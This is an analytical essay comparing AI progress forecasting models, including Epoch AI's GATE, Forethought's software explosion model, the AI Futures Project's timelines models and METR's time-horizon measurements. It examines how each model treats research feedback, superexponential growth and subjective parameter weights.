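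Someone who believes a = 1.2 and someone who believes a = 0.8 would both leave the switch on, even though the first expects an explosion and the second expects progress to slow down after full automation. That difference is most of what people mean when they disagree about research feedback. The second person can't express their view by turning the switch off, because that would also remove any help AI gives on the way to full automation.

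### Estimating the strength of the loop

What matters for acceleration is the ratio r = a/b, which economists call the returns to research effort. Under full automation with a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. (The ratio decides whether progress accelerates, and the difference a − b decides how quickly.)

Epoch AI tried to estimate r from past software research. Its best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers record how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI converted these improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests run on proposed changes as the research input. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is just over one standard error below the threshold.

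The median estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software were all above 1, but none significantly. Each estimate relies on a single average growth rate and a count of published authors. The vision and reinforcement learning data also don't quite match the argument for acceleration. They measure how efficiently a system trains or learns from data, but the argument requires systems that need less compute to run, since only these let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Epoch AI puts more trust in the chess estimate. For the whole American economy, earlier work by Bloom and colleagues gives an r of about 0.32.

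Applying any of these numbers to full automation raises a more basic problem. The simple equation treats research as thinking alone, but AI progress also requires experiments. If better software doesn't make experiments much cheaper, a company could have many more automated researchers and still have to wait for results. Epoch AI acknowledges that the equation would then overstate the case for acceleration. It also notes that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because new chips let researchers try new ideas.

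In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden include experiments directly. They define research input as

R = L^α × C^(1 − α),

where L is cognitive labour, which is proportional to software after full automation, and C is computing power for experiments, which they hold constant. Doubling the software now raises R by a factor of only 2^α. The effective value of a is therefore smaller, and r is smaller in the same proportion. They also adjust the historical estimates to allow for AI systems that become smarter as well as more numerous.

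Davidson and Houlden give r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimate a probability of about 60% that progress will accelerate after automation. They spread r evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the distribution above 1, the threshold for acceleration. If the range had ended at 2.5, the probability would have been 50%. A reader who finds 60% too high can therefore say which end of the range they dispute.

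Sampling r keeps much more information than putting a 60% weight on "accelerates" and a 40% weight on "does not". With b = 1, an r of 1.05 shortens each doubling by 3% and an r of 3.6 shortens it by 84%. Both count as acceleration, but over any period that matters to a forecaster, an r of 1.05 is hardly different from steady growth.

Their model also lets r change within a run. Software can't improve forever, so they assume a ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the software that first automates AI research. Each doubling of software lowers r by a constant amount, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings, an r that starts at 1.2 falls to 1 after five or six doublings. Progress accelerates until software is about fifty times better, then begins to slow down with most of the improvement still to come. Labelling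 this run "feedback on" or "explosion" would leave out the change from acceleration to slowdown.

Forethought's paper cites Erdil and Barnett as sceptics who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. If that means acceleration ends there, the model can roughly reproduce their view with an initial r of 1.1, because r then falls to 1 after about three doublings. On this reading, the sceptics' view is quite close to the median in one parameter and far from the off setting.

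### Slowing down from a higher speed

The value of r does not determine the jump in speed when automation arrives, which Davidson and Houlden treat as a separate parameter. They imagine an AI company replacing each of its human researchers with thirty equally capable AI systems that think thirty times as fast, which multiplies cognitive labour by 900. The speed-up is much smaller because computing power for experiments is limited. They estimate from surveys of researchers and some rough modelling that software progress would become between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

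A loop that is too weak to accelerate can therefore still change the forecast. In Forethought's model, software is assumed to have recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up reduces this to about eleven days. With a = 0.8 and b = 1, each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows to its old pace after fifteen doublings. Ignoring the ceiling, those fifteen doublings take about a year and a half, compared with almost four years at the old pace.

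So someone who is confident that r is below 1 should still expect a burst of rapid progress. If a model has only one switch for the entire loop, she has to choose between runs that may explode and runs that leave out the burst. She needs two inputs, one for the size of the initial jump and one for what happens afterwards.

Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that AI achieves at least three years' worth of progress, at the recent overall rate, within one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years' worth. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, three years' worth of total progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

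### GATE's add-ons

In GATE, investment pays for more computation, which automates more tasks, which raises output and provides more money to invest. Epoch AI's documentation calls this loop the model's core dynamic, and users can't switch it off. They can switch on three add-ons that weaken it, which the documentation lists as investor uncertainty, labour reallocation (the movement of workers between tasks) and the positive externalities of research. The *GATE* paper counts only two add-ons because it treats labour reallocation as part of the automation module.

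An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions in GATE, and by default it knows how automation will turn out and takes every benefit to society into account. Real companies invest less in research than such a planner would, because some of the benefits go to their competitors and to the public. The externalities add-on represents this with a number ξ. At ξ = 10, the planner decides how much to spend as if only a tenth of each research dollar did any good, and it never revises that assumption, even when the research turns out better than it expected. The add-on has no effect at ξ = 1 and gets stronger as ξ rises, so it can be adjusted gradually as well as switched off.

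The other two add-ons give the planner doubts about how far automation can go and keep workers from moving out of automated tasks. (The paper updates the doubts by ordinary conditional probability rather than by the equal split in Epoch AI's worked example.)

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) compares the default run with one that uses all three mechanisms together. The modified run sets ξ to 10 and assumes that investors see a 50% chance that at most 30% of tasks can be automated and a 50% chance that all of them can. In the default run, the world economy may grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. In the modified run, it grows by 12% a year at 40% automation. Growth still becomes explosive (more than 30% a year) around full automation.

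They conclude that rapid growth is more robust than they expected. The result at 40% automation supports this, since 12% a year for the whole world would match the fastest growth that East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century. The result near full automation is a weaker test, because by then only one of the three brakes, the undervaluing of research, still slows growth. The planner's doubt about whether full automation is possible ends once automation passes 30%, and displaced workers' ability to move to the remaining tasks no longer matters when AI can do every task.

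The comparison also changes three things at once, so it can't show how much each contributes. Potlogea and Ho report some of the separate effects on investment. In the default run, the planner puts 24% of world output into AI in the first year, or about $25 trillion. Adding the research externality barely changes that figure. Adding investor uncertainty as well reduces it to about 15%, which is still far above actual investment.

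All the add-ons are off by default, although Potlogea and Ho consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They explain that adding brakes until the results look reasonable would risk building the desired answer into the model. This is a fair reason to keep the default simple, but it means that visitors to the website first see a forecast its developers don't believe. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the results are conditional on the assumptions and are not its own predictions.

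All three mechanisms slow growth. GATE has no corresponding switch for someone who thinks it is too slow, and it cannot produce a software explosion of the kind Davidson and Houlden describe at any plausible setting. In the *GATE* paper, software improves according to the same kind of growth law, but R is money spent on research, with no separate term for AI researchers, so AI can speed up research only by increasing investment. According to Potlogea and Ho, software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. Believers in a software explosion expect it to happen inside AI companies before the rest of the economy has changed much, so Epoch AI would have to change an equation to include their view.

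### Speed-ups in the AI Futures Project's models

The *AI 2027* forecast represented research feedback more crudely. In its more elaborate version, called benchmarks and gaps, the forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on a set of research engineering tasks, then added time for abilities that those tasks don't test. They then shortened the total to allow for AI's help with research. They assumed that this help sped up research by about 10% at the start, and that the speed-up rose steadily towards a much larger factor at the superhuman coder milestone. The adjustment applied in every branch, including those labelled exponential.

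Switching off research feedback moves Lifland's original median about four years later. The most likely year in his distribution barely changes, probably because AI can save little time in runs that reach the milestone within a year or two. Looking only at the most likely year would therefore understate the effect of research feedback.

Those four years measure the effect of a loop with a flaw that the AI Futures Project later corrected. Under the old equations, if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, the growth rate of software would also double permanently, which corresponds to setting b to zero in the growth law. With a and b both equal to 1, and human effort growing as before, a permanent doubling of research input makes software grow faster only until the greater difficulty of further improvements cancels the extra effort. Growth then returns to its old rate, leaving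 software twice as good as it would have been. If software normally doubles every year, the total gain is one year of progress, whereas the old equations added an extra year of progress every year.

This correction and a lower estimate of early speed-ups together delay the superhuman coder by about two years in the December 2025 model. Research feedback is on in both the older and newer models, but they represent very different views of research.

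The AI Futures Model's website has checkboxes, among its advanced parameters, that disable certain features for users who want a simpler model. Sliders on the main page control the parameters that affect the results most. Research feedback involves two mechanisms that users need to distinguish. One is the automation of coding, which lets a company set up experiments faster. The other is the automation of research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Removing one leaves the other in place, and removing both would still leave superexponential growth in time horizons, which is separate from research feedback in the model.

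Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better research taste gets more out of the same experiments, so the AI Futures Project expects taste to drive any explosion, and tests whether it could do so alone. The test assumes full automation of research, no further gains in coding or computing power, and no upper limit on intelligence. It checks whether each doubling of research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research, takes less time than the one before.

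With median parameters it doesn't. The ratio of successive doubling times is

2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2,

so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations doublings get faster, and in 17% each takes no more than 0.7 times as long as the last, which is roughly what the *AI 2027* model assumed. (The same model gives another 38%, for the chance that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence is at least as fast as the older model's median.) Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which the forecasters based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other skills.

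Treating the loop's strength as a number also allows it to be correlated with other inputs. The AI Futures Project assumed that if AI's coding ability improves quickly, its taste probably does too. Among simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a stronger taste loop than the *AI 2027* model had. A switch that turned the loop on or off in every run would lose this connection between early dates and fast progress afterwards.

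The gap between this 38% and Davidson and Houlden's 60% doesn't measure the size of the disagreement, because the AI Futures Project tests whether taste alone could make progress accelerate, while Davidson and Houlden count all the cognitive work that AI does. The two also measure progress in different units. A simulation that fails the taste test can still have a fast takeoff, because the AI Futures Model includes growing computing power and better coding, which the test leaves out.

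## Putting exponential and superexponential growth on one scale

AI systems might improve at long tasks faster and faster even if they gave researchers no help. If a time horizon grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals. If it grows superexponentially, each doubling takes less time than the one before, perhaps because an AI that can manage a one-month project has little more to learn before it can manage a two-month one. If it grows subexponentially, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

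The AI Futures Project represented this dispute in three ways within a year. In April 2025 its forecasters put weights on the three kinds of growth. In May they let superexponential growth begin at a randomly drawn point. In December they replaced the separate cases with a single number that can take any value in a range.

### Weights on three curves

The simpler version of the April model, called time horizon extension, starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. They then asked when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder.

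They disagreed about how long that is. Nikola Jurkovic, who was working part-time at METR, chose 1.5 months. Eli Lifland chose 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real work timed against the best engineers. But METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and METR's human testers were often new to the code, so an AI could do well on the tasks and still fall short in a company.

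Lifland gave 45% to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential and 10% to subexponential. Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%. These were judgements, based on a few data points and an intuition about long tasks. Each simulation picked one kind of growth at random according to the weights. Each doubling then took 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more, and no run used a rate in between. (AI's help with research then sped up all three.)

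### How d bends the curve

As in the invented models A and B, let each doubling take d times as long as the one before. (The AI Futures Project later named d the doubling difficulty growth factor.) If the first doubling takes T, n doublings take

T + Td + Td² + … + Tdⁿ⁻¹ = T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d).

If d is 1, every term equals T and the total is nT. If d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings take a total of T/(1 − d). With T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, that is 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029.

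Solving for the horizon after t months gives

H(t) = H₀ × [1 − (1 − d)t/T]^(−k), where k = ln 2 / ln(1/d)

and H₀ is the starting horizon. The bracket reaches zero at the infinite point, and after that the formula means nothing. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who published a long critique of the model in June 2025, asked it for the horizon in 2030 and got a complex number.

Lifland and Jurkovic measure horizons in working time, with 160 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is 240 hours, which is 960 times the starting horizon and takes about 9.9 doublings to reach. Lifland's threshold of 10 years is 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times the starting horizon and takes about 16.3 doublings. The table gives the waiting times in months when T is 4.5, excluding any speed-up from AI's help with research.

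| d | To 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | To 10 years (Lifland) | Difference | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 37 | 8 | 45 |
| 0.92 | 32 | 42 | 10 | 56 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 51 | 15 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 43 | 68 | 25 | 450 |
| 1 | 45 | 73 | 29 | never |
| 1.1 | 71 | 168 | 97 | never |

Lifland's threshold is 83 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference delays the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by almost 29 months under exponential growth and by eight years under the model's subexponential growth. Under superexponential growth with d = 0.9, the delay is less than eight months. Two people who disagree widely about what a superhuman coder has to be able to do will then nearly agree on when it arrives, because the curve is so steep by the time it reaches either threshold.

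The result seems robust to the threshold, whose value nobody knows, entirely because the forecast uses a superexponential curve. For a reader who rejects superexponential growth, the threshold matters a great deal.

The steepness also affects the mixture. Every superexponential run reaches an infinite horizon after ten times its first doubling time, T. T has an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, so about 80% of these runs do so between 25 and 90 months after the start, or between spring 2027 and autumn 2032, whatever threshold they use. AI's help with research brings these dates forward. Lifland put almost half his weight on these runs, and his median for the whole model was August 2027.

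### A random starting point

In a May 2025 appendix to his forecast with Jurkovic, Lifland alone revised the model, partly in response to criticism from Peter Johnson. The revised model let growth become superexponential partway through a run, whereas the April model fixed the type of growth at the start. Growth was superexponential from the start in 25% of runs and subexponential throughout in another 10%. In the rest, it was exponential until the horizon reached a randomly drawn length, and superexponential afterwards. Lifland also made the rate at which doublings shorten uncertain, where the April model had fixed it at 10%.

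Suppose the change comes when the horizon reaches eight hours, five doublings and 22.5 months after the start. If doublings then shorten by 10% each, starting from 4.5 months, the horizon reaches 1.5 months at month 41 and 10 years at month 54, so the two thresholds are now 13 months apart. The horizon becomes infinite at month 67.5 instead of month 45.

According to the critique, it is unclear why anyone should expect a delay like this. Growth has already been exponential for a while by this stage of a run, so a recent acceleration in METR's data can't be the reason. Lifland answered that the theoretical case for superexponential growth gets stronger as horizons get longer. Going from 100 years to 1,000 seems likely to be much easier than going from one day to ten days, but it is less clear that going from one week to ten weeks would also be much easier.

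The random starting point alone moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder five months later. The full set of revisions moved it 18 months, to February 2029, mostly because of a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. In the more elaborate benchmarks-and-gaps version, the random starting point moved the median a month earlier, because that version starts extrapolating from a longer horizon, where growth is more likely to have already turned superexponential.

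The revision moved the median later even though it allowed superexponential growth in more runs. In April, 45% of Lifland's runs stayed exponential however long the horizon became. After the revision, about 90% could eventually turn superexponential, and a run stayed exponential only if it reached the threshold before its turning point. Someone who expected METR's trend to continue would have agreed more with the new dates but less with the assumptions behind them.

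### One number for all three kinds of growth

The December 2025 model drops the categories and treats d as an uncertain quantity with a median of 0.92. Growth is superexponential when d is below 1, exponential when d is 1, and subexponential when d is above 1.

It also applies d to effective compute instead of time. The first doubling requires a certain number of orders of magnitude of effective compute, call it τ, and each later doubling requires d times as many as the one before. An infinite horizon requires τ/(1 − d), or 12.5τ at the median. (The April model did something similar more crudely, by counting progress in months at the 2024 pace.)

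If effective compute grows tenfold each year, a first doubling of 4.5 months corresponds to τ = 0.375. The infinite point is then 4.7 orders of magnitude away, which the horizon reaches in 4.7 years. But if growth in effective compute halves after two years because companies run short of chips or money, the remaining 2.7 orders of magnitude take 5.4 years, for a total of 7.4 years. The curve still has an infinite point, but its date depends on everything that affects the growth of effective compute, including AI's own contribution to research.

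A continuous d represents the dispute better than three categories did. In the table, the dates for d = 0.99 and d = 1 are only five months apart at Lifland's threshold and two months apart at Jurkovic's, although d = 0.99 gives an infinite horizon in 2062 and d = 1 never gives one. The weights put these two views in different categories but grouped d = 0.99 with d = 0.9, which reaches Lifland's threshold 31 months earlier than d = 0.99 does.

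A drawback of the change is that a single d applies from the present onwards, which leaves out the delay Lifland had added in May. He thought intuitively that doublings become noticeably easier somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. To test this, he estimated how hard each doubling would be without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. His estimates implied that the formula is too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He tried several other functions but found none that was as simple and matched his estimates better, so the project kept the formula.

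### The argument from infinite horizons

An AI that outperforms people on coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI requires only a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to rise from minutes to infinity within a finite amount of progress. Exponential growth can't do this, because a finite number of doublings leaves the horizon finite, so growth has to become superexponential at some point. This is the main argument in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), and METR made a similar one when it introduced the measure.

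The argument depends on measuring a task by how long people take to do it. On that scale, an infinite horizon means only that the AI can do whatever people can do, at the required success rate. If the horizon instead measured a task's intrinsic difficulty, an infinite one would be absurd, because some tasks will always be too hard. The project also requires the AI to work at least as fast as a typical engineer and to use no more than its share of the company's computing power.

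Even on this definition, a superhuman AI might have a finite horizon. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than a person would. If success rates fall for people and AIs alike as tasks get longer, even a superhuman AI may drop below 80% at some length. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic gave this as a reason to doubt that horizons would ever be infinite.

By December Lifland leaned the other way, partly because of a thought experiment about human programmers sped up a hundredfold. They could make a hundred attempts at a task in the time allowed for one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is above 80% whenever p is more than about 1.6%. Their horizon is then infinite unless ordinary programmers almost always fail at very long tasks. But the programmers also have to be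 able to tell which attempt worked, which may be most of the difficulty for a large piece of software with no clear test of success.

A physicist who commented on the December model made a different objection. He argued that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon will always be finite, even if it grows to 10,000 years. An AI also doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A software engineer might spend ten years of a forty-year career writing software, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would exceed what any one person achieves.

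The AI Futures Project answered with a toy model. Suppose a person's performance on a task rises with the time t spent on it as h₀ + ht, and an AI's as a₀ + at. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but it gains less from each extra hour. The person catches up at

t* = (a₀ − h₀)/(h − a),

and this is the AI's horizon. As the AI gets better at using extra time, a approaches h and the horizon shoots up. Once a reaches h, the person never catches up, and the horizon is infinite although the AI itself has improved only gradually.

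The toy model doesn't settle which curve is right, however, because that depends on whether AI will overtake people at making use of extra time or only get closer and closer to them. If a closes in on h at a steady rate while the AI's head start stays the same, each doubling of the horizon takes half as long as the last. This corresponds to d = 0.5, which is far more extreme than anything the project proposes. If the gap between a and h instead halves every few months, the horizon doubles every few months, so growth is exponential and the horizon never becomes infinite.

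The physicist was not persuaded, and pointed out that AI systems get diminishing returns from extra computation and eventually stop improving, so straight lines describe them poorly. He also guessed that a one-month horizon at 80% success might be enough for a superhuman coder, and that the exponential trend would continue long afterwards, much as chess engines have kept improving since they passed the best players. If he is right about the threshold, the argument over infinity matters less for the forecast, because changing d from 1 to 0.92 shortens the forecast by 13 months at Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months, compared with more than 31 months at Lifland's threshold of 10 years.

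If the argument from infinite horizons works, it implies that the curve must bend at some point. The bend might come so late that growth looks exponential until AI has nearly overtaken people. The AI Futures Project accepts this possibility but thinks a gradual bend is more likely. The argument doesn't support a specific value such as 0.92, or imply that doublings should already be getting easier.

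### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

The project's other main argument is about the skills that tasks of different lengths require. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge. Moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take more skill at planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. A long project requires these skills both overall and in each of its parts, so an AI that improves at them should improve at long tasks of every kind.

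For language models, titotal found this hard to believe because the models learn from examples, and there are many more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur who copies code and follows instructions might finish a week-long job, but a year-long job takes someone with long experience.

With d = 0.9 and an eight-hour working day, the formula implies that the horizon grows from one month to two in 37% less time than from one day to two. It later grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, at the ordinary pace of research. A company would add hardly any chips, data or staff in that time, and titotal asked what else could make its AI so much more reliable.

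A defender could answer that very little would need to change by then. Suppose an AI makes a fatal mistake with a small probability e in each hour of work. It has an 80% chance of finishing an N-hour task when (1 − e)^N = 0.8, so its horizon is about 0.22/e hours. If it catches and repairs a share c of its mistakes in time, the horizon becomes 0.22/[e(1 − c)]. Raising c from zero to 50% doubles the horizon, as does raising it from 50% to 75% or from 75% to 87.5%. An AI that already repairs nearly all of its mistakes therefore needs only a small increase in c to multiply its horizon by ten.

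*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, claims that this is already happening in part of software engineering. On tasks whose results are easy to check, AIs can keep finding and fixing their errors, and Redwood Research thinks growth in AIs' 50% horizons on these tasks is now well into the superexponential stage. On many other tasks, AIs are held back by poor judgement and by mistakes they have trouble recognising. If that is right, d is lower for some kinds of work than for others. An AI company's programmers do both kinds, so a model with one d for all coding averages over a difference that may determine when full automation arrives.

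The April write-up gave a third argument for superexponential growth, which the forecasters have since withdrawn. Lifland and Jurkovic cited the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it, which was reportedly seven months for GPT-4 and about one for Grok 3. But if two models are finished a year apart and the delay falls from seven months to one, their releases are only six months apart, so progress measured by release dates looks twice as fast as it was. As titotal pointed out, this counts against a real acceleration.

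Lifland came to think that the project had not developed its case enough when it published the April model. Even so, he concluded that he should have given superexponential growth more than 45%.

### Where the curve starts

The formula for the infinite point, T/(1 − d), contains neither the starting horizon nor the threshold, so an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes. Someone who reran the April model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal took this as a sign that something was wrong with the curve.

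The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling because, in its view, how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. A horizon of one millisecond is almost 20 doublings below 15 minutes. If d is 0.9 and the doubling at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the doubling at one millisecond should take about 36 months, and the AI would need 26 years to reach 15 minutes. The whole curve, including the infinite point, moves to the right.

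This answers the objection in principle, but the user has to know about it, because changing only the starting horizon gives a nonsensical forecast without warning. The May revision partly builds in the connection, because a lower starting horizon leaves more ordinary doublings before superexponential growth begins. However, its schedule of turning points starts at the current horizon by default, so a user who lowers that horizon has to extend the schedule by hand.

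The exchange also shows that the measured horizon contributes little to a superexponential forecast. The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends on the current doubling time, which can be estimated roughly from past data, and on d, which comes mostly from the two arguments above.

### Two curves through the same points

A constant d produces only one of many families of superexponential curves. To show how much the choice of family matters, titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to the 11 data points in METR's original series.

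One was the AI Futures Project's curve without research speed-ups. Its best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and a d of about 0.92. The other was

H(t) = 9.5 minutes × 2^(0.1t² + 2.17t),

with t in years. Here the number of doublings is a quadratic function of time, so doublings get steadily faster but the horizon is always finite. The two curves are almost indistinguishable over the period covered by the data. By 2030 the first has become infinite, while the second has reached only a few months.

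With those fitted numbers and a start in spring 2025, the constant-d curve passes Jurkovic's 1.5-month threshold in early 2028 and Lifland's 10-year threshold later that year. The quadratic curve passes the first about a year and a half later, in mid-2029, and the second about two and a half years later, in mid-2031. METR's data gave no reason to prefer either curve.

No single value of d can reproduce the quadratic curve. Its second doubling takes 96% as long as its first, but its seventeenth takes 98% as long as its sixteenth, so d rises slowly towards 1 as horizons grow. Lifland's intuition about long tasks implies the reverse, with d near 1 for short tasks and lower for long ones. A probability distribution over constant values of d, however wide, cannot represent either view exactly.

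It also leaves out the possibility that progress stops. With d above 1, growth slows but never ends, and the horizon eventually passes any given length. Another of titotal's curves levels off at a horizon of ten hours, a figure he called arbitrary, and never reaches either threshold.

The AI Futures Project agreed that many different lines fit the past data, and Lifland conceded that his choice of function was fairly arbitrary. He still found the quadratic curve less plausible than his own. That is reasonable if one accepts the argument from infinite horizons, which the quadratic curve contradicts. But the choice of curve then rests almost entirely on that theoretical argument rather than on the fit to METR's data.

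### The effect on the forecast date

The April model gives January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth, a gap of only 20 months. In the table above, the same two curves are 36 months apart at Lifland's threshold. Most of the difference comes from AI's help with research, which grows over the course of a run and so shortens a long wait more than a short one.

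Daniel Kokotajlo tried the comparison in the December model, using his own settings, as the AI Futures Project reports. Replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also replaced the long-run doubling time with the roughly four-month one seen in recent models, the exponential run gave 2030. (He kept the other settings fixed in both runs, and was not sure that he should have.)

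A shorter doubling time therefore recovers four of the five years. Someone who believes in superexponential growth and someone who believes that a faster exponential trend began in 2024 can give dates about a year apart, and a reader who sees only those dates could not tell that they disagree about the curve.

Kokotajlo prefers the superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but he did not see the recent acceleration as evidence for it. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some where nobody expects superexponential growth. A simpler explanation is that in 2024 companies began to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. They can't keep increasing it at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run rate. If it does, his exponential date is closer to 2034 than to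 2030.

The choice of curve also made the horizon threshold look less important than it is. In the December model, Lifland's median for the horizon an automated coder needs was about 125 years, compared with 10 years for the superhuman coder in April, even though the automated coder is the less demanding milestone. Raising the threshold from 10 years to 125 adds 3.6 doublings. With a first doubling of 4.5 months from a 15-minute start, these take 16 months under exponential growth and less than four months at d = 0.92.

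### METR's 2026 measurements

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reports that 50% time horizons doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Superexponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single change from a slow exponential trend to a faster one.

METR measured a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. The average doubling took 5.7 months between the first two models and 3.2 months between the last two. A smooth curve through all three points requires a d of about 0.86, which is more extreme than the AI Futures Project's median, but two exponential trends that meet in early 2025 fit the points just as well.

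If doublings were getting steadily shorter, the change should also be visible within the last of these periods. METR measured a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The doubling time was about three months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, and two months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. These figures are too erratic to reveal a gradual trend. METR's March 2026 correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, which is enough to change the last two doubling times considerably.

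More measurements of the same kind would not help much, because METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. The four doublings from one hour to 16 hours take 4T under exponential growth and about 3.5T with d = 0.92. An exponential trend with a doubling time 11% shorter would also take about 3.5T, and nobody knows the doubling time to within 11%.

The curves separate clearly only at longer horizons. If both start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve with d = 0.92 is 16% higher after one year, 2.5 times as high after two years and 19 times as high after three. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, because building long tasks and timing people on them is so expensive. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were accelerating towards infinity or still doubling at a steady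 pace. By May 2026 METR could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours.

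## Where the weights and probabilities come from

METR's measurements can't yet distinguish exponential from superexponential growth, so a modeller who assigns a weight to each needs another source for the weights. A weight may be one forecaster's judgement or an average of several people's, and the modeller may since have updated it using data. These origins support different conclusions, but a reader who sees only "45%" can't tell which one applies.

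### One person's judgement

Cotra chose the weights on her anchors herself. Lifland and Jurkovic each set their own weight on superexponential growth, at 45% and 40% respectively, and published both. The AI Futures Project has continued this practice, with a separate set of parameters for each forecaster and, since August 2026, personal weights on the three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive.

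A weight of this kind is a credence, one person's degree of confidence in a hypothesis given everything they know. It is roughly the odds they would accept in a bet. Readers can ask for the reasons behind the weight and use a different number if those reasons don't convince them, but they can't infer from it that other experts would agree.

Credences on questions like these are also less steady than they look. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that in 2020 she would have given meaningfully different probabilities on another day or if the question had been framed differently, so the weights on her anchors were presumably no steadier.

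Her new probabilities for transformative AI were about 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Readers noticed that the chance per year roughly halves after 2026 and then more than doubles after 2030, and saw no reason for the dip.

A forecaster can also adjust the inputs until the model gives the date they already expected. One reader of Cotra's 2020 report changed each parameter in her spreadsheet to a value that seemed more accurate and got a median of about 2030. A sceptic asked whether the reader had started with an intuition about the date and chosen the parameters afterwards. The reader replied that working with the model had changed the intuition, which may well be true, but nobody else can check it. The AI Futures Project's forecasters try to avoid this problem by choosing parameters without looking at the resulting dates. But Lifland had already seen the results of a simpler uplift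 model when he chose his uplift parameters for the full model.

### A poll of colleagues

Epoch AI polled its own researchers to set several defaults in a 2023 forecasting model based on what it calls the Direct Approach. The idea is that an AI could probably do scientific research if it could write papers that a judge can't distinguish from an expert's. The model therefore estimates how much training compute an AI would need to fool a judge over a text of a certain length. The poll's 80% interval for this length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

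The poll also informed a "slowdown factor", which is the amount of text a human judge needs divided by the amount a perfect statistical judge needs. Its median is 53, and the middle 70% of the distribution runs from about 10 to 290. Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective of the parameters, because there are no reliable data yet on how fast trained judges can spot an AI's writing.

This range of opinion has a large effect on the compute requirement. Raising the slowdown factor from 10 to 290 lowers the requirement by nine or ten orders of magnitude, before Epoch AI's later adjustments. A judge who needs ten times as much text will miss errors ten times as large. Under the model's scaling law, reducing a system's avoidable prediction error tenfold takes about six and a half orders of magnitude more compute.

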